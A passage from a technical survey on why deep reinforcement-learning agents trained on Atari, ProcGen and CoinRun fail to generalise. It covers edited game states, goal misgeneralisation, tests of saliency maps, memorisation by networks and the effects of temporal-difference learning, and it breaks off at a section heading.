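In Amidar, a relative of Pac-Man, the player moves along a grid of lines and scores the first time it covers each segment. Five enemies patrol the grid, and touching one ends the run. Witty and colleagues wrote their own copy of the game, Intervenidar, that lets them set its hidden state directly. The agent still gets only the usual four greyscale frames. They trained an improved DQN for about 50 million actions, until its reward stopped rising, and then made five kinds of edit before the start of a run:

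- remove between one and four enemies;
- shift one enemy by up to 20 steps along its path;
- add one vertical line segment;
- fill in between one and four segments that do not touch each other;
- start the player on a random free tile, at least one tile away from any enemy.

Each edit produces an unreachable state that would hardly trouble a human player. Filling a segment even brings the player closer to finishing the board, yet in one example a single filled segment cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude. Filling segments and moving the start did the most damage overall. The agent mostly stood still, and the run often ended before it had covered one segment.

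Filling four of the grid's 88 segments removes less than 5 per cent of those available, which can't account for the collapse. Benchmark agents trained on these two versions reached 77 and 90 per cent of the normal score, so both are playable. With enemies removed, the benchmark agent reached only 14 per cent, so it is useless as a standard for that edit. The tested agent did better in off-policy states than in the edited games, where its runs were consistently shorter and its value estimates less accurate.

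In the original game, these errors were small and split about evenly between overestimates and underestimates, but in off-policy and unreachable states the agent consistently overestimated its reward. Across the experiments, the agent collected less reward when it overestimated more. An explanation based on the network's own estimates, such as "it moves here because it expects more points here", is therefore least reliable where the agent is about to fail.

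Witty and colleagues also compared the activity of the network's last layer in the edited games with its activity in training. The edits that hurt performance most produced activity furthest from anything in training, so the network was not simply representing the new positions as old ones. Such unusual activity could warn that an explanation is being applied to unfamiliar states, though the evidence is a correlation in one game.

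The collapse is not very surprising, since agents trained on ten levels in the maze experiments also failed on new ones. The edits also show which details the policy depended on. This agent performed better when an enemy was moved than when the board was slightly too full.

The researchers tried three remedies. Stopping training earlier lowered the score on the original game and helped a little on the edited ones. Smaller networks also helped somewhat, mostly when the dense layers were halved. Starting every training run with 50 random actions worked much better. It nearly doubled total reward from human starts and in all five edited versions, though the reward remained very small where the original agent had earned almost nothing. In the game with a shifted enemy, the agent came close to one that had trained on that version.

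Witty and colleagues tested whether the random openings had taught the network better visual features. They froze the convolutional layers, replaced the enemies' fixed timetable with a rule that depends on the nearby track, and retrained only the later layers for 25 million steps. If the frozen layers held generally useful features, the retrained agent should have learned the new game well, but the agents with random openings had no consistent advantage. They had done better in edited states, evidently without learning more reusable features, although the two usually go together in image recognition. An improvement in behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what the features record.

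### Keeping the skill and missing the coin

The Amidar agent stopped playing sensibly when its game changed, but an agent can also keep playing skilfully towards the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation, and their main example is the missing CoinRun test. They trained agents on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved it to a random but accessible place. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

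A success rate alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. This is weak evidence of even partial success, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent, and a player who cannot see the coin will sometimes run into it. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect that the trained agent was better at staying alive, since it ran past coins it could have taken.

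Training on a hundred thousand different levels did not prevent the failure when the coin was always at the end, but Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

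Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a wrong goal or just malfunctioning. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed policies d

p_agt is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is trying to maximise some reward function, and p_dev is its probability if the agent is a "device" that follows a policy with no goal behind it. Each is a sum over the possible reward functions or policies, weighted by a prior η. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when test reward is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average. The result depends on the chosen η, and the paper computes the sums only for a small grid world. In the corridor, "always go right" would fit either description, as a device that pushes right or as an agent that wants to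 be at the right-hand wall. Both predict the same moves there, so the choice between them matters little to someone who only wants to predict the policy.

Other rival descriptions do make different predictions. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the tall wall that marks the end of a level, but further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured "move right". They also found that the part of the network that estimates value and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the goal. The value part responded to location in a way the action part did not. Inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates could therefore produce a goal that its actions don't follow.

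Their other environments show how these substitutes vary:

- A mouse that always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the training position varied within a small region around the corner, the agent still relied on location, and it stopped only when the region was quite large.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases.
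- In a maze of keys and chests, only opening chests earned reward, and training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With the proportions reversed, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

The yellow line is a special case because the training did not establish whether colour or shape mattered. The explanation "it goes to the yellow thing" is more accurate than "it goes to the line", but it would be harsh to call the agent's choice an error.

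### Testing what a saliency map suggests

Edits to a game are most informative when they test a definite claim, and many such claims come from saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reviews 90 papers and finds 46 claims about agents that rest on saliency maps. Forty of them offer an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three come with further experimental evidence. For one of the three, Annasamy and Sycara ran a test that adds an object to the screen. Some of the other claims cannot be falsified. One says that the agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this.

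The paper proposes a fixed form for such claims: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. It then uses the claim to predict how the saliency map should change when the game changes. Saliency methods blur or mask pixels, which gives the network images the game could never produce. Editing the game's state avoids this, as long as the edit preserves the relation being tested. Mirroring the whole scene, for example, preserves "the ball is above the paddle". But teleporting the player changes several relations at once, so the result could have several causes.

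The first case is from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, so people say that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks are shifted sideways. In the experiment, the highlight faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern. Evidently, tunnels in general did not cause the highlight. But the experiment measured saliency and not where the ball went, so it discredits the map as evidence of aiming without proving that the agent can't aim.

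The second case, in Amidar, did measure behaviour. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The display has no effect on the game, but Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a memorised route could use the score to tell how far along it is. The researchers edited the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it, and counting down from 3,000. All four edits reduced the reward to some degree, usually because the agent died early, yet the score's saliency over time stayed almost the same as without the edits. The display evidently affected the agent's play, but the maps didn't show how much harm changing it would do. A readable account of the policy would easily leave out this shortcut, since nobody describing good play in Amidar would think to mention the score display.

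The third case rested on a mistaken impression that enemies lit up as they came near the player, which suggested that the agent watches for close enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies were weak and differed in sign, ranging from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, none of the correlations exceeded 0.07 in size.

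### The Pong agent and the other paddle

A map can mislead even when it highlights all the right objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes maps of Pong agents that mark the ball and both paddles. An agent can return the ball by watching the opponent, because the computer-controlled opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, which makes the paddle's height a good guide to the ball's. Yet anyone who knows Pong will conclude from the maps that the agent watches the ball and moves to meet it.

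The idea came partly from a policy that people can read. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) presents SCoBots, agents that extract objects and the relations between them, and whose decisions can be written as a tree of simple tests. The tree for Pong uses the vertical distance between the two paddles. The paper suggests that the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable cue than the ball, which flickers on the screen. To check this, the researchers ran the agent in modified games, including one where the opponent is invisible but keeps playing.

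That tree describes a SCoBots agent, not the pixel-based networks. Blüml and colleagues tested those networks on a version of Pong they call LazyEnemy, in which the opponent freezes while the ball travels towards the agent and moves again once the agent has returned it. The ball behaves as before, and the opponent is, if anything, easier to beat. A DQN that won the normal game by 19 points on average lost this one by 15.

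The result rules out the explanation that the agent only follows the ball. It doesn't quite prove that the agent follows the opponent's paddle, because a frozen opponent is also unfamiliar, and the Amidar agent failed in unfamiliar positions without any such simple explanation. A more direct test would be to shift the opponent's paddle by various amounts and check whether the agent's paddle shifts with it.

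### Making games easier

LazyEnemy belongs to HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 or more Atari games. Blüml and colleagues had no access to the games' source code, so their program overwrites values in the console's memory while the game runs. For LazyEnemy, the program reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball moves toward the agent, writes the opponent's previous height back into memory.

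Most of the variations make a game easier or change only its appearance. Earlier tests often used harder versions, where a lower score is difficult to interpret because the agent may have relied on a shortcut, or may have learned the game properly and met a problem beyond its skill. Lack of skill is not a plausible explanation when an agent still fails to get the chicken across the road in Freeway after the cars stop moving.

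They tested agents on 17 games and 32 variations of them (the text also gives the number as 30 in one place, but the full list has 32 names). The agents had trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames, and each played 30 runs per version. The training methods were DQN, three of its descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), and PPO and IMPALA, which learn action probabilities directly. Here i-DQN means "iterated" DQN, which is unrelated to Annasamy and Sycara's interpretable network of the same abbreviation. IMPALA refers here to the training method, which was paired with a more complex network than the standard one.

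The table gives average scores before and after the change for some of the games, with human players for comparison.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | i-DQN | M-DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player turns red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
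| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,667 → 328 | 3,961 → 1,412 | 3,652 → 631 |

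To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play from each figure:

change = [(new score − random score on the new game) − (old score − random score on the old game)] / |old score − random score on the old game|

A change of −100 per cent means the agent does no better than random play. The formula, applied to the published averages for the 15 games that people also played, gives a median change of −98 per cent for PPO, −96 for i-DQN, −95 for DQN, −92 for M-DQN and −83 for IMPALA. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the 17 games, and they did no better in Pong or Freeway. The choice among the DQN variants made little difference.

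IMPALA did best of these methods, and its average over the changed games stayed above expert human level, even though it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games and fell to zero in Kangaroo. In Breakout, it could lose three quarters of its points and still beat the expert's score of 30.5. Its success in Freeway was also fragile, since in another variation that stops all the cars it scored 11 and PPO scored 39, reversing their order. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's smoother training updates may explain its results, but they did not isolate the cause.

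SCoBots lost the least, about 20 per cent overall and less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. These agents receive a description of the objects instead of pixels, so a change of colour does not affect them. Their scores were also lower to begin with. In Breakout they scored 21 both before and after the change of colour, while PPO's score fell from 391 to 4. Object descriptions did not prevent losses when the game itself changed, and in the new Ms Pac-Man maze the SCoBots score fell from 3,620 to 90.

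The Pong result also depends on the agent's visual input. PPO agents given only binary masks of the objects scored 19 in normal Pong and still scored 12 against the lazy opponent, even though the masks include the opponent's paddle. But these agents had trained for only 40 million frames, and shorter training also helped slightly in Amidar, so the masks may not be the only reason they did well against the lazy opponent.

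Kangaroo needs a different explanation from Pong. The player is a mother kangaroo who earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey. According to Blüml and colleagues, agents put fighting before the rescue, so removing the monkeys removes what they had learned to do for points. This strategy was not a mistake in the original game, where the agents were trained only to increase the score. But the edit still shows that "she climbs up to rescue her joey" is a false explanation, because if it were true, she would reach the joey more easily with no monkeys in the way.

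### Whether changed games are a fair test

Someone could object that all of these tests are unfair, because the agent trained on one game and the researchers then marked it down for its play in another. In training, following the opponent's paddle worked as well as following the ball, so the reward gave no reason to prefer either.

Blüml and colleagues reply with results from ordinary people. They recruited players online and assigned each to one of 15 games, with 10 to 15 minutes of practice, 15 minutes on the original game and 15 on a changed version. Of the 160 who finished, 128 remained in the analysis after exclusions (another passage gives 134). Average scores were higher on the changed version in 13 games. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars, and clearly lower in Ms Pac-Man, though the drop was much smaller than any agent's. If people with half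 an hour's experience can apply their skill to the changed games, those games can't be much harder than the originals.

The reply works well for Freeway and Kangaroo, where people's scores at least doubled. It's weaker in some other games. Everyone played the changed version last, so extra practice could account for part of the gain. The participants may also have known what to expect, since a sample instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars have stopped. The percentages also exaggerate improvement by people who start with low scores. In Pong, people improved from −15.2 to −12.2, which is a 55 per cent gain under the formula because they started so close to random play. They were still losing badly, and the DQN's −15, which is supposed to be disastrous, is about what people scored in the normal game. People also already know that a red boxer is still a boxer, which no Atari agent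 had a chance to learn.

The human results show that the changed games are easy for people, but not how much we should expect of an agent that has seen only one version. The fairness of the test matters for judging the training method or deciding whether to blame the agent, but it matters less for a global explanation. "It moves its paddle to meet the ball" predicts what the agent will do when the opponent freezes, and that prediction is false whether or not the test was fair. If the explanation leaves out frozen opponents, it only describes how the agent plays Pong against one particular opponent.

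## Why reward training does not remove memorised solutions

Training never corrected the Pong agents' apparent reliance on the other paddle, because relying on the paddle earned as much reward as watching the ball. Equal reward explains how a memorised solution can survive training, but not why a network would learn that solution when a general one was also available. Researchers have proposed several causes, and the best evidence comes from experiments that remove a suspected cause and check whether the agent does better on new levels.

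### The agent produces its own training data

A policy's expected return depends only on what it does in the states it reaches:

J(π) = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σ d_π(s) π(a | s) r(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a

Here d_π(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy π spends in state s. If the policy never reaches a state, d_π(s) = 0 and that state adds nothing to the sum, which is why the three policies in the seven-cell corridor tied in training. In supervised learning, the training data stay the same however well the program does, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data and, as it improves, stops visiting the states where it used to make mistakes.

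*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) shows how reward training can let a policy rely on an irrelevant detail. An agent moves on a cross-shaped grid towards a goal in the centre. It trains on four tasks, each with its own background colour and starting arm. Along the best path from the northern arm, the correct move is always down and the background is always the same colour. The other arms work the same way, so a policy that looks only at the colour makes every move correctly. Extra passages connect the tips of the arms. An agent that used them would find the same colour paired with a different correct move, but a well-trained agent has no reason to go there.

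The remedy, also called Explore-Go, begins each run with a random number of exploratory steps (up to eight on this grid) and trains the policy only on what follows. Agents trained with and without Explore-Go solved the four training tasks about equally well, but the Explore-Go agents did significantly better on backgrounds of a new colour, over 100 repetitions. No move changes the background, so agents could not have reached these test states in training. The extra exploration had made colour a poor guide to the right move. Random opening actions may have helped the Amidar agent in a similar way.

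The results on ProcGen are much weaker. Random steps don't get far in those games, so Weltevrede and colleagues trained a second agent to seek out unfamiliar states for up to 200 steps before the main agent took over. Test scores did not differ significantly in 11 of the 16 games, looked better in three and slightly worse in two. In the three better games, other objects move by themselves, so the scene changes even if the agent barely moves. The researchers suspect that their second agent explored badly. The main agent also had less experience to learn from, because the exploratory steps counted toward the same total. Narrow experience has been shown to cause memorisation on the small grid, but it is only a plausible cause in these larger games.

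### Details that identify a level

Exploration can only help if some reachable state breaks the link between the irrelevant detail and the right action, and sometimes no such state exists. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that rely on parts of the picture with no bearing on how the game works. In Sonic the Hedgehog, for example, the agent earns reward by moving forward through a level, but saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average score on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for the standard Atari network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for the deeper IMPALA network, with a spread of about 40 between runs.

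To isolate the effect, they built families of levels with identical rules and different pictures. If s is the underlying state, then on level θ the agent sees

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function f is the same on every level and produces features such as the look of the characters and monsters. The function g_θ differs between levels and produces features such as the scenery, and h combines the outputs of f and g_θ into one observation.

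In the simplest version, the state is a list of 100 numbers. A fixed matrix W_c turns it into 100 numbers that mean the same thing on every level, and a level-specific matrix W_θ turns it into 1,000 numbers of "scenery". The policy is a matrix that converts the whole observation into an action. Suppose the best action in state s is Ps. On a single training level, the following policy is then optimal for any value of α:

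action = α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = Ps

The two sides are equal because both matrices preserve the state exactly (W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ are identity matrices). The policy ignores the scenery when α = 1 and uses only the scenery when α = 0. These two policies agree in every possible state of the training level, so no amount of exploration there could favour either one. On a new level, W_θ is different and the scenery term gives the wrong action.

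For a one-step version of this task, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random initial weights can't remove the scenery term, so a generalisation gap must remain. In experiments on the full task, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery values. Adding more linear layers reduced the gap, even though a stack of linear layers can express only policies that a single matrix can. A network's design evidently affects which of several equally rewarded policies training finds.

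A similar effect appears in CoinRun, a less artificial task. Song and colleagues trained 16 networks, most of them designs borrowed from image recognition, on 100 levels. All of them scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new levels. Three versions of one design, with 50, 101 and 152 layers, scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on new levels, so adding layers alone did not help that design.

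### Larger networks that memorise less

Song and colleagues also tested memorisation by hiding f(s) and showing the network only the scenery, converted into an image. Nothing the network learns from this can carry over to new levels, so a good training score must come from memory. The table gives the results for the matrix version of the task.

| Network | Weights | Could memorise | Could not memorise |
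|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Atari network | 600,000 | 30 levels | 50 levels |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 levels | 5 levels |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | – | 2 levels |

By contrast, bigger convolutional networks memorised more in the mazes of Zhang and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the tests changed different things. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a network but kept its general design. The first two networks in the table differ in structure as well as size, and the size difference of less than 4 per cent can hardly explain a drop from 30 levels to 2. The IMPALA networks use residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output, and IMPALA-LARGE has more of them.

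The networks also had different things to memorise. In the mazes, the walls and objects looked the same on every level, and the network only had to recognise the level and store which objects were worth collecting. In Song and colleagues' test, the network had to work out the underlying state from a picture that was scrambled differently on each level, and then produce a precise action.

Failing to memorise two levels might also mean that the network trained badly, especially since Song and colleagues kept the training settings fixed across designs. But bad training can't fully explain the failure, because the same three networks rank in the reverse order on new levels. IMPALA-LARGE does best and the standard Atari network worst, both in CoinRun and in the artificial tasks when f(s) is visible. As in the mazes, a network's size doesn't show how much it has memorised. Song and colleagues also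 leave open whether their findings on network design apply to Q-learning, since they tested methods that train the policy directly.

### Predicting how long a level will last

Many agents learn a policy (the actor), which outputs action probabilities, together with a value function (the critic), which estimates future reward. The two usually share most of their network layers. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that estimating future reward encourages memorisation because it requires information that the policy doesn't need.

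Their example is a pair of levels from Ninja, a ProcGen game that pays 10 points for reaching a goal to the right. The two opening scenes differ only in decoration, and the right action in both is to move right. A trained agent takes 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so their opening values differ. With γ = 0.99, for example, they would be 10 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 7.9 and 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 6.1. The rest of the level is off screen, so the critic can predict these values only by recognising the level, perhaps by its background colour. An actor that shares the critic's layers also gets features that encode the background.

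The value estimates match what this account predicts. For an agent trained on 200 levels, the estimate rose almost in a straight line over the course of a Ninja level, as if the network had stored how many steps remained. This pattern was absent for an agent trained on 10,000 levels. Across six agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those trained on more levels had higher test scores and less accurate value estimates. This is weak evidence by itself, because training on more levels makes every kind of memorisation harder.

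Raileanu and Fergus therefore changed the network. Simply giving the actor and critic separate networks doesn't work, because the actor then gets too little useful training signal and fails to learn even the training levels. In their method, DAAC, the actor's network also predicts the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The advantage should depend much less on how many steps remain. Averaged over the 16 ProcGen games and scaled so that the ordinary method, PPO, scores 100, DAAC scored 131 on training levels and 162 on test levels. Some of the improvement is thus just better learning, but the gain on new levels is about twice as large.

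They also tested two partial versions of DAAC on four games. One had separate networks but still trained the actor's network to predict the value. The other used a single network to predict both the advantage and the value. Both did worse than the full version on new levels, which suggests that value prediction is harmful when it shapes the actor's features. Both also did worse in training, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate memorisation. Raileanu and Fergus also say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage helps.

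A further version, IDAAC, directly targets the suspected information about time. It trains a second network to guess which of two observations came first in a run, and trains the actor's features to make that guess impossible. The average test score rose only from DAAC's 162.3 to 163.7, with a spread of about 6 between runs. Either DAAC had already removed most of the information about time, or that information caused little of the loss in test score.

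DAAC's critic still memorises the length of levels, and its value estimates still rise in a straight line, but its actor doesn't use the critic's features. Finding level-specific information in an agent therefore doesn't show that its policy depends on that information.

### Narrow updates in temporal-difference learning

Q-learning moves its estimate for one state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Methods that correct one estimate with another in this way, whether they learn Q-values or the value function V, are called temporal-difference learning, and the practice is known as bootstrapping. The alternative, Monte Carlo learning, waits for the end of the run and uses the rewards that actually followed. In a table, a correction changes a single entry. In a network, it changes shared weights, which alters the estimates for other states as well.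 This side effect is called interference, and Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it for two states u and v as the inner product of two gradients:

ρ̄(u, v) = ∇V(u) · ∇V(v)

Each gradient lists how strongly the estimate responds to each weight. If the two estimates depend on separate weights, as in a table, the product is zero and updating the estimate for u doesn't change the one for v. If the product is positive, raising the estimate for u also raises the one for v. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network with no interference can't generalise, but one with a lot of interference may still generalise wrongly.

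Bengio and colleagues compared ordinary image classifiers with agents that uncover a hidden image patch by patch and guess what it shows. Classifiers with low interference tended to have a small generalisation gap, but among temporal-difference agents with enough training data, those with low interference tended to have a large gap, as a lookup table would. The pattern is not very robust, because when they pooled all training set sizes, the correlation for these agents was too weak to show a clear trend, and the size of the training set explained most of the gap.

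Their Atari experiments give a clearer contrast. They updated a network on one moment of play and measured how the error changed at moments up to 30 steps earlier or later. When the network was trained to match an expert agent's finished value estimates, an update also reduced the error at moments within about ten steps. With Q-learning, this benefit was less than a tenth as large.

An example suggests why. Suppose there are no rewards, γ = 1, and the estimates for successive states are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Each estimate is 1 lower than the next, so each should go up, and an update that raises several neighbours at once helps them all. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are the same size, but every second estimate should go down. An update that raises several neighbours at once now moves about half of them the wrong way. Bootstrapped targets keep changing during training, so such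 conflicts keep arising, and a network can avoid them by treating neighbouring states separately.

If this is right, less bootstrapping should mean more sharing. Bengio and colleagues tested this with TD(λ), a method that relies fully on the next estimate when λ = 0 and approaches Monte Carlo learning as λ nears 1. As λ increased, the gradients at neighbouring moments in Ms Pac-Man became more alike. The experiment changes the suspected cause directly, but it measures gradients rather than performance on new levels. Bengio and colleagues write that a full description of the mechanism "remains elusive".

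Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mathematical account. They split the error in a table of values into patterns across the states, which are the eigenvectors of the policy's transition matrix. Each pattern has an eigenvalue μ between −1 and 1. At μ = 1 the error is the same in every state, and at μ = −1 it changes sign with every step. After training for time t, each pattern has shrunk by the factor

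exp(−t(1 − γμ)) under temporal-difference learning, and exp(−t) under Monte Carlo learning.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, temporal-difference learning reduces an error that is the same in every state at a rate of 0.01, and an error that changes sign from one state to the next at a rate of 1.99, about 200 times as fast. Monte Carlo learning reduces both at the same rate. A temporal-difference learner therefore fits sharp differences between successive states early and the broad shape of the value function late. These rates are exact only when the values are stored in a table. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained this way learns early to distinguish neighbouring states, and has lost some of its ability to generalise by the time it learns the broad shape.

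They checked this in networks by measuring update rank. Starting from the same weights each time, they made one update for each of a set of observed transitions and recorded how it changed the estimates for all the states in the set. The changes form a matrix with one row per update. For a lookup table, each update affects only its own state, so the matrix has full rank. For a network with a single weight, every update has the same pattern of effects, so the rank is one. In Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of DQN agents rose during training until their updates resembled those of a table. Without rewards, it stayed low. In ProcGen, DAAC's separate critic had a higher update rank than the actors, at least early in training.

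Update rank covers only states the agent has met, so Lyle and colleagues needed another test for new levels. They used distillation, training a fresh network to copy a PPO agent's finished policy. The copy never has to fit the misleading early targets. Distillation improved test scores significantly in five ProcGen games, including BigFish and Chaser, but the effect varied considerably between games. It also replaces changing targets with fixed ones, which could account for some of the improvement.

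### When the best training policy is the wrong one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that maximising training reward would be the wrong aim even if a better network or learning rule avoided all of these biases. They imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so it earns more reward in training by using the map. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, looking through the windows would work better in new zoos.

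Ghosh and colleagues express the problem as an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent can't see the whole state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part is due to lack of knowledge. Let D be everything the training levels reveal, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given D, that the true environment is M. Each run begins by drawing one environment at random from P(M | D). The agent plays in that environment for the whole run and observes its states, but never learns which environment it is in. If the probabilities are well chosen, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time.

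A guessing game shows what this changes. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it, choosing from ten labels. A wrong guess costs 1 point and the same picture stays. A correct guess costs nothing and ends the run, which otherwise stops after 20 guesses. The agent can learn the right label for every training picture, after which it always scores 0. Suppose that it then meets a new picture, and that the training data support a probability of 0.64 for "shirt" and 0.36 for "coat". It could act in several ways:

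| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0.36 × (−20) = −7.2 |
| Guess at random each time, "shirt" with probability 4/7 and "coat" with 3/7 | −0.96 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 × (−1) = −0.36 |

The last strategy, elimination, is the best possible, but it requires remembering the first guess. Without memory, the best policy is random. If it guesses a label with probability q, it makes 1/q − 1 wrong guesses on average before guessing that label. Ghosh and colleagues show that the expected number of wrong guesses is lowest when each q is proportional to the square root of the label's probability, which gives 4/7 and 3/7 here. The expected number in the second row is therefore 0.64 × 3/4 + 0.36 × 4/3 = 0.96 (the limit of 20 guesses makes almost no difference).

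Standard training produces the first strategy, because the best policy for a fully known environment needs neither memory nor randomness. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN on 10,000 such pictures. On new pictures, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same mistake to the end. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and an agent that used elimination. All three did equally well in training, but the DQN scored worse than the other two on new pictures.

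Keshari's ProcGen results partly fit this account, since sampling actions from the policy's probabilities beat greedy selection in Miner but not in FruitBot. Ghosh and colleagues wouldn't expect randomness to help everywhere. The amount of randomness should depend on how uncertain the agent is, so that a maze agent acts decisively in familiar mazes and explores at random in confusing ones. They prove that general methods of adding randomness, which ignore this uncertainty, can fail badly.

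Their remedy, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. It then combines them so that any action one policy strongly favours remains likely. LEEP beat PPO on new levels in three of four ProcGen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell below that of its untrained network, while LEEP's did not. Four policies that shared the decisions without the penalty also beat PPO but scored lower than LEEP. So part of the gain comes from using several networks, and the rest supports the theory only indirectly, since LEEP has no memory and can't use elimination.

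### Which causes the experiments separate

In the matrix task of Song and colleagues, the generalisation gap appears without a value function or bootstrapping, because training can use the exact gradient of the cost. Limited exploration isn't needed either, since the competing policies agree in every state of a training level. Level-specific details can therefore be enough to cause memorisation. On the cross-shaped grid, irrelevant details and narrow experience act together, because the colour is a useful cue only if the agent stays on its usual paths. Explore-Go changed the agent's experience on that grid while keeping the training levels and learning method the same, so it isolates the effect of exploration.

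The guessing game separates the effect of strategy from the effect of network quality. The DQN and the version that guesses at random after a mistake use the same network and make the same first guess, so only the later guesses can explain the difference in their scores. The ProcGen results for LEEP don't include a test that separates these effects as clearly.

Distillation separates the effect of the training method from the effect of the training data. The copy trains on states that the original agent visited, without extra levels or wider exploration, so its advantage on new levels must come from the training method. The original agent may generalise less well because of temporal-difference learning, changing targets or the need to predict values.

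Value prediction and bootstrapping are the hardest to tell apart. DAAC keeps the critic's training signal out of the actor's network, which would help whichever one causes the problem. Raileanu and Fergus define the critic's target as the total discounted reward that followed, which involves no bootstrapping, but Lyle and colleagues say the critic receives only temporal-difference gradients. A cleaner test would be to train one shared network to predict values with bootstrapping and an identical one without it, then compare how well their policies play on new levels.

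## Reading the features without an input

An agent can store details that its policy never uses, as DAAC does. An explanation of the whole policy therefore has to describe the features that the actions depend on, without tying them to one screen. Annasamy and Sycara designed the i-DQN, an interpretable Q-network, for this purpose. It produces pictures that each correspond to an action and an expected return rather than to an input. After studying the pictures and trying a few altered game situations, they concluded that the network's features are "extremely shallow".

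Shallow features record particular visual arrangements, such as the player at one spot in a maze, rather than relations between objects, such as a pellet directly ahead of the player. "Shallow" here doesn't refer to the number of layers. If Atari agents in general have only shallow features, explanations that mention chasing, avoiding or collecting are mostly false.

### How the network computes a Q-value

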